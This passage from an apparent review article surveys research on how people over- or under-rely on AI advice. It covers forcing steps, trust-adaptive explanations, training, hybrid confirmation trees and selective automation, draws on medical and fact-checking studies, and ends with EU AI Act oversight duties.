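The researchers also asked whether forcing steps mainly help people who enjoy demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They split the participants at the median score for this trait. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised accuracy from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers on the question of which ingredient to remove. On the harder measure, which also required the best replacement, high scorers improved from 2% to 11% and low scorers from 3% to 6%, but only the high scorers' gain was significant.

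Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing steps could widen the gap between high and low scorers. The evidence for this is weak, because both groups gained almost equally on the easier measure. The high scorers liked the forcing designs clearly less than the simpler ones, while the low scorers rated the two about the same. The high scorers were therefore more likely to turn the feature off, even though they gained at least as much from it as the low scorers.

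### The cost of slowing every decision

Other evidence is less encouraging. In the reanalysed experiments on rearrest and everyday images, answering first brought the amount of advice people took closer to the ideal but didn't help them choose which advice to take.

Questions about the advice have not clearly helped either. In the diabetes experiment by Chen and colleagues, one group answered questions from the AI meant to make them reflect on its suggestions, and another had to state how confident they were. Neither group became significantly more accurate, but the groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. Bo and colleagues had people draw the AI's conclusion for themselves, which helped somewhat on reasoning questions but made them worse at using advice about the jars.

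All of these steps take time. Suppose a clinic's software makes 100 suggestions a day, five of them wrong, and staff wait 30 seconds for each, or 50 minutes in total. If the wait works as well as Buçinca and colleagues' forcing steps did on average, it stops staff from following about 16% of the wrong suggestions, or fewer than one a day. Staff would wait about an hour for each wrong suggestion the delay leads them to reject, and they might also reject some correct ones.

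Friction on every answer, like a constant disclaimer, doesn't show people which answers to doubt. A nurse who has to wait each time may soon spend the wait looking at her phone. If the software asks for her own answer first, she can type anything to get to the advice. If she has to request the advice, she may stop requesting it, and would then miss the AI's good advice as well as its mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest keeping the strongest forcing steps for the few cases where they are likely to improve the final decision. The AI's confidence could be used to pick those cases. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, pausing before only the less confident half of the AI's answers would halve the waiting time. The pause would still come before seven of the eight wrong answers, but before only 18 of the 42 right ones.

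### Responding to the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* used a different trigger, the person's own trust in the AI. People with degrees answered school science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, in the following steps:

1. The person answered alone.
2. The AI gave its answer and a confidence score, and the person made a final choice.
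3. The software revealed the right answer, and the person rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.
4. If the rating was 4 or lower, the next piece of advice came with a few sentences supporting it. If it was 9 or 10, the advice came with one or two reasons why it might be wrong. At ratings in between, the AI's behaviour didn't change.

The researchers first ran the experiment without the fourth step, to see whether trust predicted errors. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Trust and how often people switched to the AI's answer had a correlation of between 0.80 and 0.95, but this compares averages at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Küper and colleagues' much weaker correlations among dermatologists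 are a better guide to how well trust predicts what one person will do.

When trust was low, supporting reasons reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. When trust was high, opposing reasons reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. The sum of the two error rates fell by up to 38% with supporting reasons and up to 36% with opposing reasons. These falls are larger than the largest fall in the error each kind of reason was meant to reduce, so the other error must also have fallen in at least one setting for each. A change in caution alone would not normally lower both errors, so people in those settings probably got better at telling right advice from wrong.

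A further experiment replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions. Thirty people received its advice unchanged, and another 30 received it with reasons that depended on their trust.

| When | Measure | Advice unchanged | Advice adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust of 0–4 | Acceptance of right advice (H) | 35% | 56% |
| Trust of 9–10 | Acceptance of wrong advice (F) | 56% | 42% |
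| Both | Gap between H and F | 17 points | 32 points |
| Both | Right final answers | 58% | 68% |

Part of the wider gap could come from correcting caution that was too high at some moments and too low at others. This alone would have widened the gap to only about 19 points, by a rough signal detection estimate. The rest of the increase suggests that people were also better at telling accurate advice from inaccurate advice, although the samples are small.

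Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers produced the opposing reasons. The model reasoned through each question ten times and gave the most common answer. When a person's trust was high, the software showed the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer, if there was one. The opposing reasons therefore appeared only on questions where the attempts disagreed, which were probably the ones the model was more likely to get wrong.

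Giving reasons on every problem worked less well. The doctors' decisions were less accurate with constant supporting reasons than with none. On science questions with a well-calibrated AI, people with low trust rejected more correct advice when they always saw supporting reasons. The researchers suspect that people had seen too many persuasive explanations for wrong answers and stopped believing them. With an overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse with constant opposing reasons than with no reasons. These results, which appeared within a single session of 30 problems, support the idea that people learn to discount an aid they see all the time.

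The researchers also tested pauses on the science questions. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced inappropriate reliance and improved their accuracy. When trust was low, a ten-second message before the advice, saying that the AI was thinking, did little. A pause gives people time to examine an answer they might otherwise trust too readily, but no new reason to accept one they distrust. People shown supporting reasons also had to wait 15 seconds before making their final choice, so the experiments don't fully separate the effect of the reasons from that of the extra time.

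The method is hard to use outside an experiment, partly because the software asked people to rate their trust after every problem. When the researchers tried instead to infer trust from what had happened in earlier problems, their best approach had a correlation of about 0.5 with people's ratings, and every approach was poor at detecting very high or very low trust. People also learned the right answer after each problem, which rarely happens in a job. Without that feedback, their trust would probably follow the AI's accuracy less closely.

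The comparisons also cover moments of high or low trust that the earlier advice had helped to create, so chance alone no longer decided who was in each group. This makes them less reliable than a comparison of everyone. Across all disagreements, the gains generally remained but were smaller.

The rule also wrongly treats all high trust as excessive. The simulated AI was only about as accurate as people working alone, who were right on 67% of the science questions and 74% of the diagnoses, so trusting it fully would be a mistake. If the AI were right 95% of the time, a trust rating of 9 would be reasonable, and the opposing reasons would mostly be reasons to reject right answers. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that future systems compare a person's trust with what the AI can do.

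### Evidence instead of an answer

An AI can also give no recommendation and leave people to weigh the evidence for rival answers. People then have no advice to accept or reject, so H and F no longer apply, but they can still make wrong decisions.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* compared this approach with ordinary recommendations. In each of 20 puzzles, 290 people saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme linked some of them. Some puzzles included words that suggested a false theme. One group had no AI. Three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, one with nothing else, one with an explanation and one with a tool for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation.

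Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they needed different amounts of evidence before saying that a theme was present. The researchers measured this with c, which here describes caution about the puzzle, not about the AI's advice. People without AI had a c of about 1.16, meaning they were reluctant to report a theme. All three kinds of recommendation lowered c significantly, by 0.19 when given alone and by 0.34 with an explanation. Exploring the evidence lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance.

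The researchers call the change a hidden bias because measuring accuracy would not reveal it. In their example, a police analyst who needs less evidence to declare a match will accuse more innocent people, even if the analyst's overall accuracy stays the same. But a lower threshold can also be an improvement, depending on which error is worse. If about half of the puzzles contained a real theme and both errors mattered equally, the best threshold would be zero, and the recommendations moved people closer to it.

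The evidence that the two approaches differ is also weak. A plain recommendation lowered the threshold by only 0.10 more than exploring the evidence did, and the standard error on each of the two reductions was about 0.06. The contrast with explained recommendations is more convincing.

People who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given a plain recommendation, and were not significantly more accurate. All the groups got better at spotting themes between the ten practice puzzles and the ten test puzzles, and the people who explored the evidence improved most. Exploring the evidence may therefore be worth the time for someone learning a task, but 20 puzzles are too few to tell. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at spotting themes, but their thresholds were no different from other people's. Knowledge of a subject may not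 protect against this effect, although the participants were members of the public and not professionals.

### Learning that AI makes mistakes

Training happens beforehand, so it doesn't slow down each decision. It can teach people that AI makes mistakes or where a particular AI makes them. General courses mostly teach that AI makes mistakes, and they have the same weakness as a general warning. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which requiring doctors to take thinking steps at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about errors in reasoning.

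Even substantial training leaves people open to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

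Physicians who received only sound recommendations named the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18 percentage points. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the difference was 14 points. If the flawed recommendations affected only the cases they appeared in, physicians got roughly 55% to 60% of those cases right.

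The trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group. Trained physicians may have resisted more of the errors than untrained colleagues would have. The trial also had no group without AI. Part of the difference between the groups must come from the benefit of good advice, since even a physician who ignored a flawed recommendation would have missed the help that the other group received. The result shows that the quality of the advice mattered a great deal to trained physicians, but it doesn't measure how often bad advice led them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

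People who know more about AI seem to take less bad advice, but also less good advice. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) studied this in an online programming experiment. In each of three tasks, participants wrote a short piece of Python code, saw a version by the AI tool GitHub Copilot, and could then revise their own. After each task, they learned how well both versions had worked. One group received bad code in the second task, and the other received good code throughout.

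The bad code contained a typical AI mistake. Copilot had access to a programmer's code but not to the data file the code was meant to process, so it guessed the file's column names, some of which didn't exist. The plan for *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* called for at least 550 participants and used a version of the weight of advice, based on how far people changed their code towards Copilot's. The researchers expected people with more AI literacy (knowledge of what AI can and can't do) to take less of the bad advice and then to recover faster, taking relatively more of the good advice in the next task. They thought these people would blame the mistake on the missing file rather than on Copilot's general ability.

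Leffrang and colleagues report that people with more AI literacy took less advice, especially when it was bad, "but not exclusively". The larger drop for bad advice suggests that they could somewhat tell good advice from bad, and the drop for good advice suggests that they were also more cautious. The researchers measured literacy with a questionnaire and didn't teach it, so the experiment doesn't show that a course would have the same effect. People who know more about AI may also differ in other ways, although the study plan included controls for programming skill and attitudes to AI.

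Knowledge of AI doesn't always make people more sceptical of it. In an experiment by Pinski and colleagues, reading about AI made people hand over about 14 percentage points more of their decisions to it. The AI improved their results on average, so this may have been sensible. In a study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who were unfamiliar with AI were seven times as likely to match their treatment decisions to its recommendations. General knowledge of AI can therefore make people rely on it more or less, depending on what they expected of it beforehand.

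### Learning where this AI makes mistakes

Training by example shows people cases that a particular system handles badly. A radiology department could mix scans its software had misread with scans it had read correctly, and have radiologists judge each one before seeing the software's answer and the true result. If the software often missed tumours in dense tissue, the radiologists would see that. They would also see where it did well, which might keep them from distrusting all of its answers.

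The limited direct evidence here is encouraging. Chiang and Yin, cited in the programming study's plan, found that a tutorial could reduce people's over-reliance on an AI in cases where they could do better than it. The quiz teams also became much better at choosing between their two AIs during the tournaments, though people who lack expertise or work alone may learn more slowly.

Training that shows people an AI's mistakes probably also needs to give them the right answers. Vicente and Matute's participants never learned which answers were right, and many went on copying mistakes they had noticed. Shaw and Nave's participants told right advice from wrong much better when they received both feedback and payment. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who used the AI and received payment but no feedback were far less accurate than people without the AI.

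The errors also need to share a feature that people can recognize when they see it again. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people would say "I don't know" more readily if they were taught how and when language models fail. Their film questions suggest one lesson to test, that a model is likely to fail on small visual details that few people have written about. The lesson from the programming experiment is narrower and easier to apply. A programmer who knows that Copilot can't see the data file can check the column names in a few seconds and accept the rest of the code if it looks sound.

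## Changing who decides: independent judgments and selective automation

Warnings, confidence scores, explanations, forcing steps and training all leave one person to tell an AI's right advice from its wrong advice, which people do badly. Designers can instead have a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person to settle disagreements, or let the AI decide some cases alone and leave the rest to people.

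### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues call the first design a hybrid confirmation tree. With mammograms, it would work like this:

1. A radiologist reads the scan without seeing the software's answer.
2. The software assesses the same scan.
3. If the two agree, their answer stands.
4. If they disagree, a second radiologist reads the scan, and that reading decides.

Nobody in the tree accepts or rejects advice, so people need to be good at reading scans but not at judging software.

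Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on the ten datasets they had used for their pooled acceptance rates, which contain 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. They simulated the tree from existing answers. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had answered without AI, then worked out what the tree would have decided from the answers of the first person, the AI and the second person.

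The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a likely range of 3.7 to 5.3. In four of the datasets, including news headlines and beer reviews, the gain could be due to chance.

The tree also needs more labour, because some cases require a second opinion. The article's results section reports that 22% to 49% of cases needed one, though the lowest figure in its table is 20%, for experienced endoscopists judging growths in the bowel. The average across the datasets is about 34%, or roughly eight second opinions for each extra right decision.

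### Why tiebreakers do better

The two designs differ only when the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in about 34 cases out of 100.

| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the AI is right (21 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Right in 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% | 17.5 |
| A second person, judging independently | 71% | 47% | 21.0 |

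Tiebreakers sided with a correct AI about twice as often as people who received its advice. They were much worse at rejecting an incorrect AI, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. The tree still performed better overall because the AI was right in more of the disagreements.

If a tiebreaker's agreement with the AI counts as accepting its advice, the tree has an H of 71% and an F of 53%. Discrimination (d′) is then 0.48, barely above the 0.43 for people who received advice, but caution (c) falls from 0.63 to −0.31. Berger and colleagues attribute the weakness of AI advice to both poor discrimination and too little use of the advice. In the pooled figures, nearly all of the tree's advantage comes from greater use of the advice by tiebreakers, who have no earlier answer to defend. Per 100 cases, the tree reduces the number of correct AI answers that people reject from 13.9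 to 6.1, but increases the number of wrong ones they accept from 2.6 to 6.9.

This exchange improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right often enough. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences held for other systems, the tree would outperform advice with any AI that was right in more than about 53% of cases.

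The tree does not clearly beat the AI alone. On the pooled counts, it would be right in about 77 of 100 cases, the same as the AI. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) had earlier tested the design on six datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and geopolitical forecasting. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets.

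### The choice of tiebreaker

The tree works less well when people are close to guessing. Berger and colleagues also compared it with advice that came with explanations or a stated accuracy. The tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three worse results were on the hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time, so a tiebreaker was little better than a coin toss. On these reviews, people who saw the AI's verdict and its stated accuracy did 6 points better than the tree, but the tree still beat plain advice because people who got plain advice used so little of it.

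The tree becomes more accurate when either person is more skilled, but the second person judges only about a third of the cases, so that role takes less of an expert's time. Berger and colleagues divided people into low, middle and high performers. When the second person was a high performer, the tree beat advice by 17 points for low performers and 5.6 points for high performers. When the second person was a low performer, the tree did 1 to 3 points worse than advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read every scan and senior doctors read only those where there is disagreement.

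### Tiebreakers who can see both opinions

The simulated tiebreakers didn't know that they were settling a dispute, whereas real ones usually do and often see what each side thought. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a similar arrangement with past scans from two British screening centres, where two people normally read each scan and others arbitrate disagreements. The researchers replaced the second reader with Google's AI for 45,602 women, and 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated and could see the AI's marks.

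The final decisions were about as good as those made with two human readers. Arbitrations rose by 53%, but total reading time fell by an estimated 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

The arbitrators, who could see the AI's opinion, rightly overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged for recall. They also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer. The original readers had missed most of these cancers, which were found only later, and in 36 of the 84 cases with a known location the AI had marked the wrong place. Still, arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in early detection. The AI or the first reader had flagged 32% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, but only 9% were still flagged after arbitration, compared with 6% with two human readers.

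Knowing that an opinion comes from an AI may add to this. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review marks that either an AI or another radiologist had made on mammograms from 220 women. For first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had made the marks, mainly because the radiologists removed more of its false alarms. Telling them the source of the marks raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. But they also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly. To get the results of the simulated tree, a hospital would probably have to hide both earlier opinions from the tiebreaker.

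### Choosing which cases to automate

The second design sorts cases before anyone sees them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out how to do this for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a claim is true.

Their method starts with a calibrated AI, which gives each claim a probability of being true. The designer shows people these probabilities and measures V(x), how often they judge correctly when shown probability x. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability x when it answers "true" and 1 − x when it answers "false". The designer automates the claims on which the AI would do better than V(x) and leaves the rest to people.

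Suppose an AI has assessed 100 claims, with these invented results:

| AI's probability that the claim is true | Claims | AI alone gets right | People who see the probability get right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 35.2 (88%) | automate |
| 65% | 20 | 13 | 13.6 (68%) | hand over |
| 45% | 20 | 11 | 12.4 (62%) | hand over |
| 10% | 20 | 18 | 16 (80%) | automate |

The AI alone would get 80 of the 100 claims right, and people who saw its probabilities would get about 77. If the AI decided the 60 claims in the top and bottom rows and people decided the other 40, together they would get 82 right.

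The same curve shows how much to tell people about the claims they receive. The designer could show the probability for each claim, either 65% or 45%, or say only that 55% of these 40 claims are true. People would get 26 claims right with the separate probabilities and 25.6 with the single figure, if they are right 64% of the time when they see 55%. Full disclosure is better here because the curve bends upwards, so its average at two points is higher than its value halfway between them. If it bent downwards, perhaps because people stopped trying once the AI sounded sure, vaguer information would work better.

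The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer words it or whether a figure of 55% describes one claim or is an average over many.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on statements drawn from Wikipedia, using GPT-4o's estimates of the probability that each was true. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They could search the internet and earned 35 cents for each right answer. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but on different statements. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had copied the AI's answer.

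The second stage compared five designs with new participants.

| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

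Automating the cases the AI was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 points over giving people advice on everything. Showing people the AI's probability for the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The curve from the first stage had predicted all five results to within 1.6 points. It was least accurate for people without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements the AI is sure about are also easier for people.

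Agarwal and colleagues then asked why people had underused the AI. People gave its probabilities roughly the weight they deserved, but gave too much weight to their own impressions. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points. These estimates assume that everyone combines the two sources in the same way, but they agree with the lie-detection experiment, where people also judged the AI roughly correctly and overrated themselves. Here too, a warning about AI errors would not have addressed the main problem. Professionals may differ, since an earlier study by Agarwal and others found that radiologists underrated the AI and were not overconfident.

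People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was 50% confident. This made their own judgments only slightly worse.

A more accurate AI leaves fewer decisions to people. Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to estimate results with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right on 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web. The best design would assign people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and reach 86.7% accuracy. If people decided everything with Sol's advice, accuracy would be 83.0%. Even the 13.9% share may be an overestimate, because the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

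### What people infer when the AI gives no answer

Handing a case over can affect how people judge it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 American clinicians descriptions of patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. An AI rated the likelihood of each. For some clinicians, it withheld ratings that were likely to mislead and displayed a message that it deferred to them. These are the results for the conditions on which the AI was nearly always wrong:

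| | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's rating shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's rating withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding bad advice prevented the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the absence of AI advice as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all ticked a box to confirm that it wasn't one. They may also have focused on the conditions that the AI did rate. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, so experience might help.

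Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to choose which ratings to withhold, so real systems would choose less well. Agarwal and colleagues' design is a possible remedy for the problem, though nobody has tested it with clinicians. It tells people how common each answer is among the cases they receive. A clinician could read, for example, that 40% of patients on whom the AI defers have pneumonia.

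### Objections and replies

The second opinions that the tree requires are easiest to justify where several people already judge each case. European guidelines recommend two readers for every mammogram, so the tree would save work there. For a task that one person does now, an organization would have to decide whether one more correct decision is worth about eight second opinions.

Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. If human and AI errors were unrelated, the tree would get about 81 decisions in 100 right, based on the pooled accuracies, instead of 77. In about 10 cases out of 100, the first person and the AI make the same mistake, so the case doesn't go to a second person. AI advice doesn't catch these mistakes either. In reply, Berger and colleagues found that in five of their six earlier datasets, people's answers resembled each other more than they resembled the AI's, which makes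 an AI a more useful second opinion than another person. That advantage would shrink if both people had consulted the same chatbot before answering.

Selective automation depends on confidence scores that pick out the right cases to automate. Gor and colleagues found that when their quiz teams and AIs disagreed, the AIs' stated confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. Agarwal and colleagues' method gives some protection because the designer must first calibrate the scores against known answers. If the scores contained no information, calibration would move them all to the AI's average accuracy, leaving no confident cases to separate from the rest. The designer also has to test the cutoffs on new cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a study that set its cutoffs using half of the patients and tested them on the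 other half.

Accountability is the main argument for the tree over an equally accurate AI. On a two-option question, the tree's final answer always matches the independent judgment of at least one person, who can take responsibility for it. Under selective automation, nobody approves the automated decisions, which made up more than half of all decisions in the fact-checking experiment. An organization can refuse to automate anything, but in that experiment accuracy was 2.6 points lower without automation.

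The harm from letting an AI decide without human approval depends on which decisions it makes. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report that an AI used in German screening tagged 57% of scans as normal. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans with that tag, or about one in 4,300. Fully automating those scans would have missed these cancers. In the group that used the AI, radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw for suspicious scans, and the accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. An AI can therefore be safe enough to clear most scans while radiologists still need to take its warnings seriously.

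The last objection is that people lose skills they no longer use. Berger and colleagues cite research in which people who relied on GPS learned their surroundings more slowly and less accurately. They argue that the tree protects skill because the first person judges every case unaided. Selective automation gives people less practice and leaves them mostly with cases that are hard for the AI. A department could also send its radiologists some of the automated scans, to keep them in practice and to check the AI. In the tree, though, a first reader who expects an AI and a colleague to catch mistakes may read less carefully. The simulations can't show this effect because they used answers from people who had no such backup.

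## Which error to prefer: stakes, fallbacks and legal duties

Many designs that reduce one of the two errors increase the other, so someone has to decide which matters more. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) argue in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* that over-reliance matters more in health work.

### The case against over-reliance

They studied Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, the women who support mothers and newborns in rural India, often with little training or supervision. They argue that if an ASHA rejects a chatbot's right answer, she falls back on her training, her supervisor and her peers, and the patient gets the care she would have had anyway. If she accepts a wrong answer, she could harm a patient by getting a dose wrong or talking a family into a bad choice. *ASHABot* (2024), a study of an earlier chatbot for the same workers, also warns that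 over-reliance can cause serious harm.

In the experiment, 61 ASHAs in Rajasthan each saw four mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations with a chatbot and said whether they would follow its advice. About half of the answers were wrong. Some questions were routine, such as when to give a vaccine. Others were harder, such as what to do when a family resists a hospital birth. The chatbot answered in one of four voices. The published percentages imply these counts for both kinds of question together:

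| Chatbot's voice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| "Most ASHAs in your area do this" | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| A story about a fellow ASHA | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Health department guidelines | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The ASHAs did not give their own answers first, so the figures here are rates of agreement. Across all four voices, they followed 74 of 123 wrong answers and rejected 18 of 121 right ones. The official voice almost eliminated over-reliance, with no sign that it made the workers reject more good advice. It was also the least popular voice, as workers chose it in 11 of 61 comparisons with another voice, compared with 53 of 61 for the fellow ASHA's story.

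Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the formal tone made workers stop and think. But the voice also changed what the chatbot claimed. A worker can't easily check a claim that another ASHA gave up when a family resisted a hospital birth, and the claim may well be true, whereas a claim that official guidelines tell her to give up contradicts her training. The official voice may therefore have worked because it made errors easier to recognize, and it could do harm on subjects her training never covered. The counts are also small, and nobody has tested whether the effect would last in daily use.

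### What rejected advice costs

The argument that rejecting advice is safe depends on what the worker would rely on instead. One ASHA said she rarely gets a phone signal at the centre where she works. Another had stopped asking about her mistakes after her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. Wadhwa and colleagues themselves write that unclear or delayed guidance can lead to a missed referral for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. These weaknesses in existing care are part of the problem the chatbot is meant to solve.

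The two errors can also lead to the same action. In the hospital-birth example, a worker could stop counselling the family either by rejecting correct advice to continue or by accepting incorrect advice to stop, and the mother would face the same risk. Over-reliance does more harm than under-reliance only if the AI's mistakes lead to worse actions than the worker's own mistakes, or if rejecting the advice means someone more reliable decides.

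Mistakes from rejecting correct advice are harder to notice, though. When a worker follows a wrong answer, the conversation shows where the mistake came from, but the result of ignoring a right answer looks like ordinary practice. In the British breast-screening study, arbitrators overruled the AI on some women who had cancer. The researchers could count these cases only because they used old scans and knew what had happened to the women since.

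An example with invented numbers shows when each argument holds. Suppose 1,000 pregnant women report severe headaches and 100 of them need urgent hospital care. Missing one of these emergencies does 20 units of harm, and sending a woman to hospital needlessly does 1 unit.

| Who decides | Emergencies missed | Needless trips | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The health worker alone | 30 | 90 | 690 |
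| The AI | 10 | 90 | 290 |
| A nurse | 5 | 45 | 145 |

If the worker has only her own judgment to fall back on, ignoring the AI adds 400 units of harm. Suppose that she and the AI would both miss the same four emergencies. The AI would then catch 26 that she would miss, and she would catch six that it would miss. For these women, ignoring the AI would be the better policy only if accepting wrong advice were more than four times as harmful as rejecting right advice. That weighting is hard to defend, because either error leaves a woman at home when she should be in hospital.

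Wadhwa and colleagues are right if the worker can always reach a nurse, because ignoring the AI and asking the nurse halves the harm. In practice, the worker may reach the nurse only some of the time. Even if waiting did no harm, she would have to reach the nurse for more than about 73% of the women to do better than the AI.

### How the balance moves as AI improves

The better the AI, the better the fallback has to be. In the same example, with needless trips unchanged:

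| Emergencies the AI misses | Harm if the worker always follows it | When ignoring it does less harm |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 890 | always, even without a nurse |
| 20 | 490 | if she reaches the nurse more than 37% of the time |
| 10 | 290 | if she reaches the nurse more than 73% of the time |
| 2 | 130 | never |

Some AI systems already outperform the professionals they advise. In the 2026 study of ear images by Yi and colleagues, the AI was right on 95 of 100 images, while the published counts imply that the clinicians alone were right on at most about two-thirds. Rejecting the AI's advice was rarely the safe choice in that study. Warren and colleagues found a much smaller margin in breast screening.

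Rarer errors may also be harder to spot, because developers probably fix the obvious ones first and users then see fewer examples to learn from. In the fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues, the best division of work between people and GPT-4o removed about 6% of the AI's errors. For the more accurate GPT-5.6 Sol, the study's estimates imply about 2%. But those estimates assume that people are as good as before at judging claims on which the AI has a given level of confidence, so they can't show whether the remaining errors are more convincing. To find out, researchers would have to give similar people advice from weaker and stronger systems on the same cases.

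One argument for caution still applies despite these improvements. Health workers make different mistakes from one another, but thousands of them may use the same software, so a single fault could harm many patients in the same way before anyone notices. This is a strong reason to monitor the software centrally, but a weaker reason for each worker to distrust every answer, since she can't see the pattern from her own few cases.

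### European law

The European Union's AI Act mainly guards against over-reliance. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The companies must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on the system's output. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

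No provision mentions under-reliance. The closest are the duty to help overseers understand what a system can and can't do, and the duty in Article 13 to state its accuracy in the instructions. Fulfilling these duties could lead overseers to accept more good advice. But a supplier could make overseers fully aware of automation bias without finding out how much correct advice they reject.

When a system identifies a person remotely by face or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This reduces false matches but increases missed ones, which is a sensible choice if a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

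These duties do not yet apply. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready.

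As of December 2026, two weaker duties are relevant to how people use AI advice. Since August, suppliers of new chatbots have had to make clear that users are dealing with an AI, but this doesn't tell users how often the AI is wrong. An AI literacy duty has applied since February 2025. It originally required companies to "ensure" that their staff knew enough about AI, but the Omnibus softened it. Cooley reports that under the new wording, governments and the European Commission are to support companies in developing that knowledge, and that companies now have less to prove.

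### US guidance on clinical software

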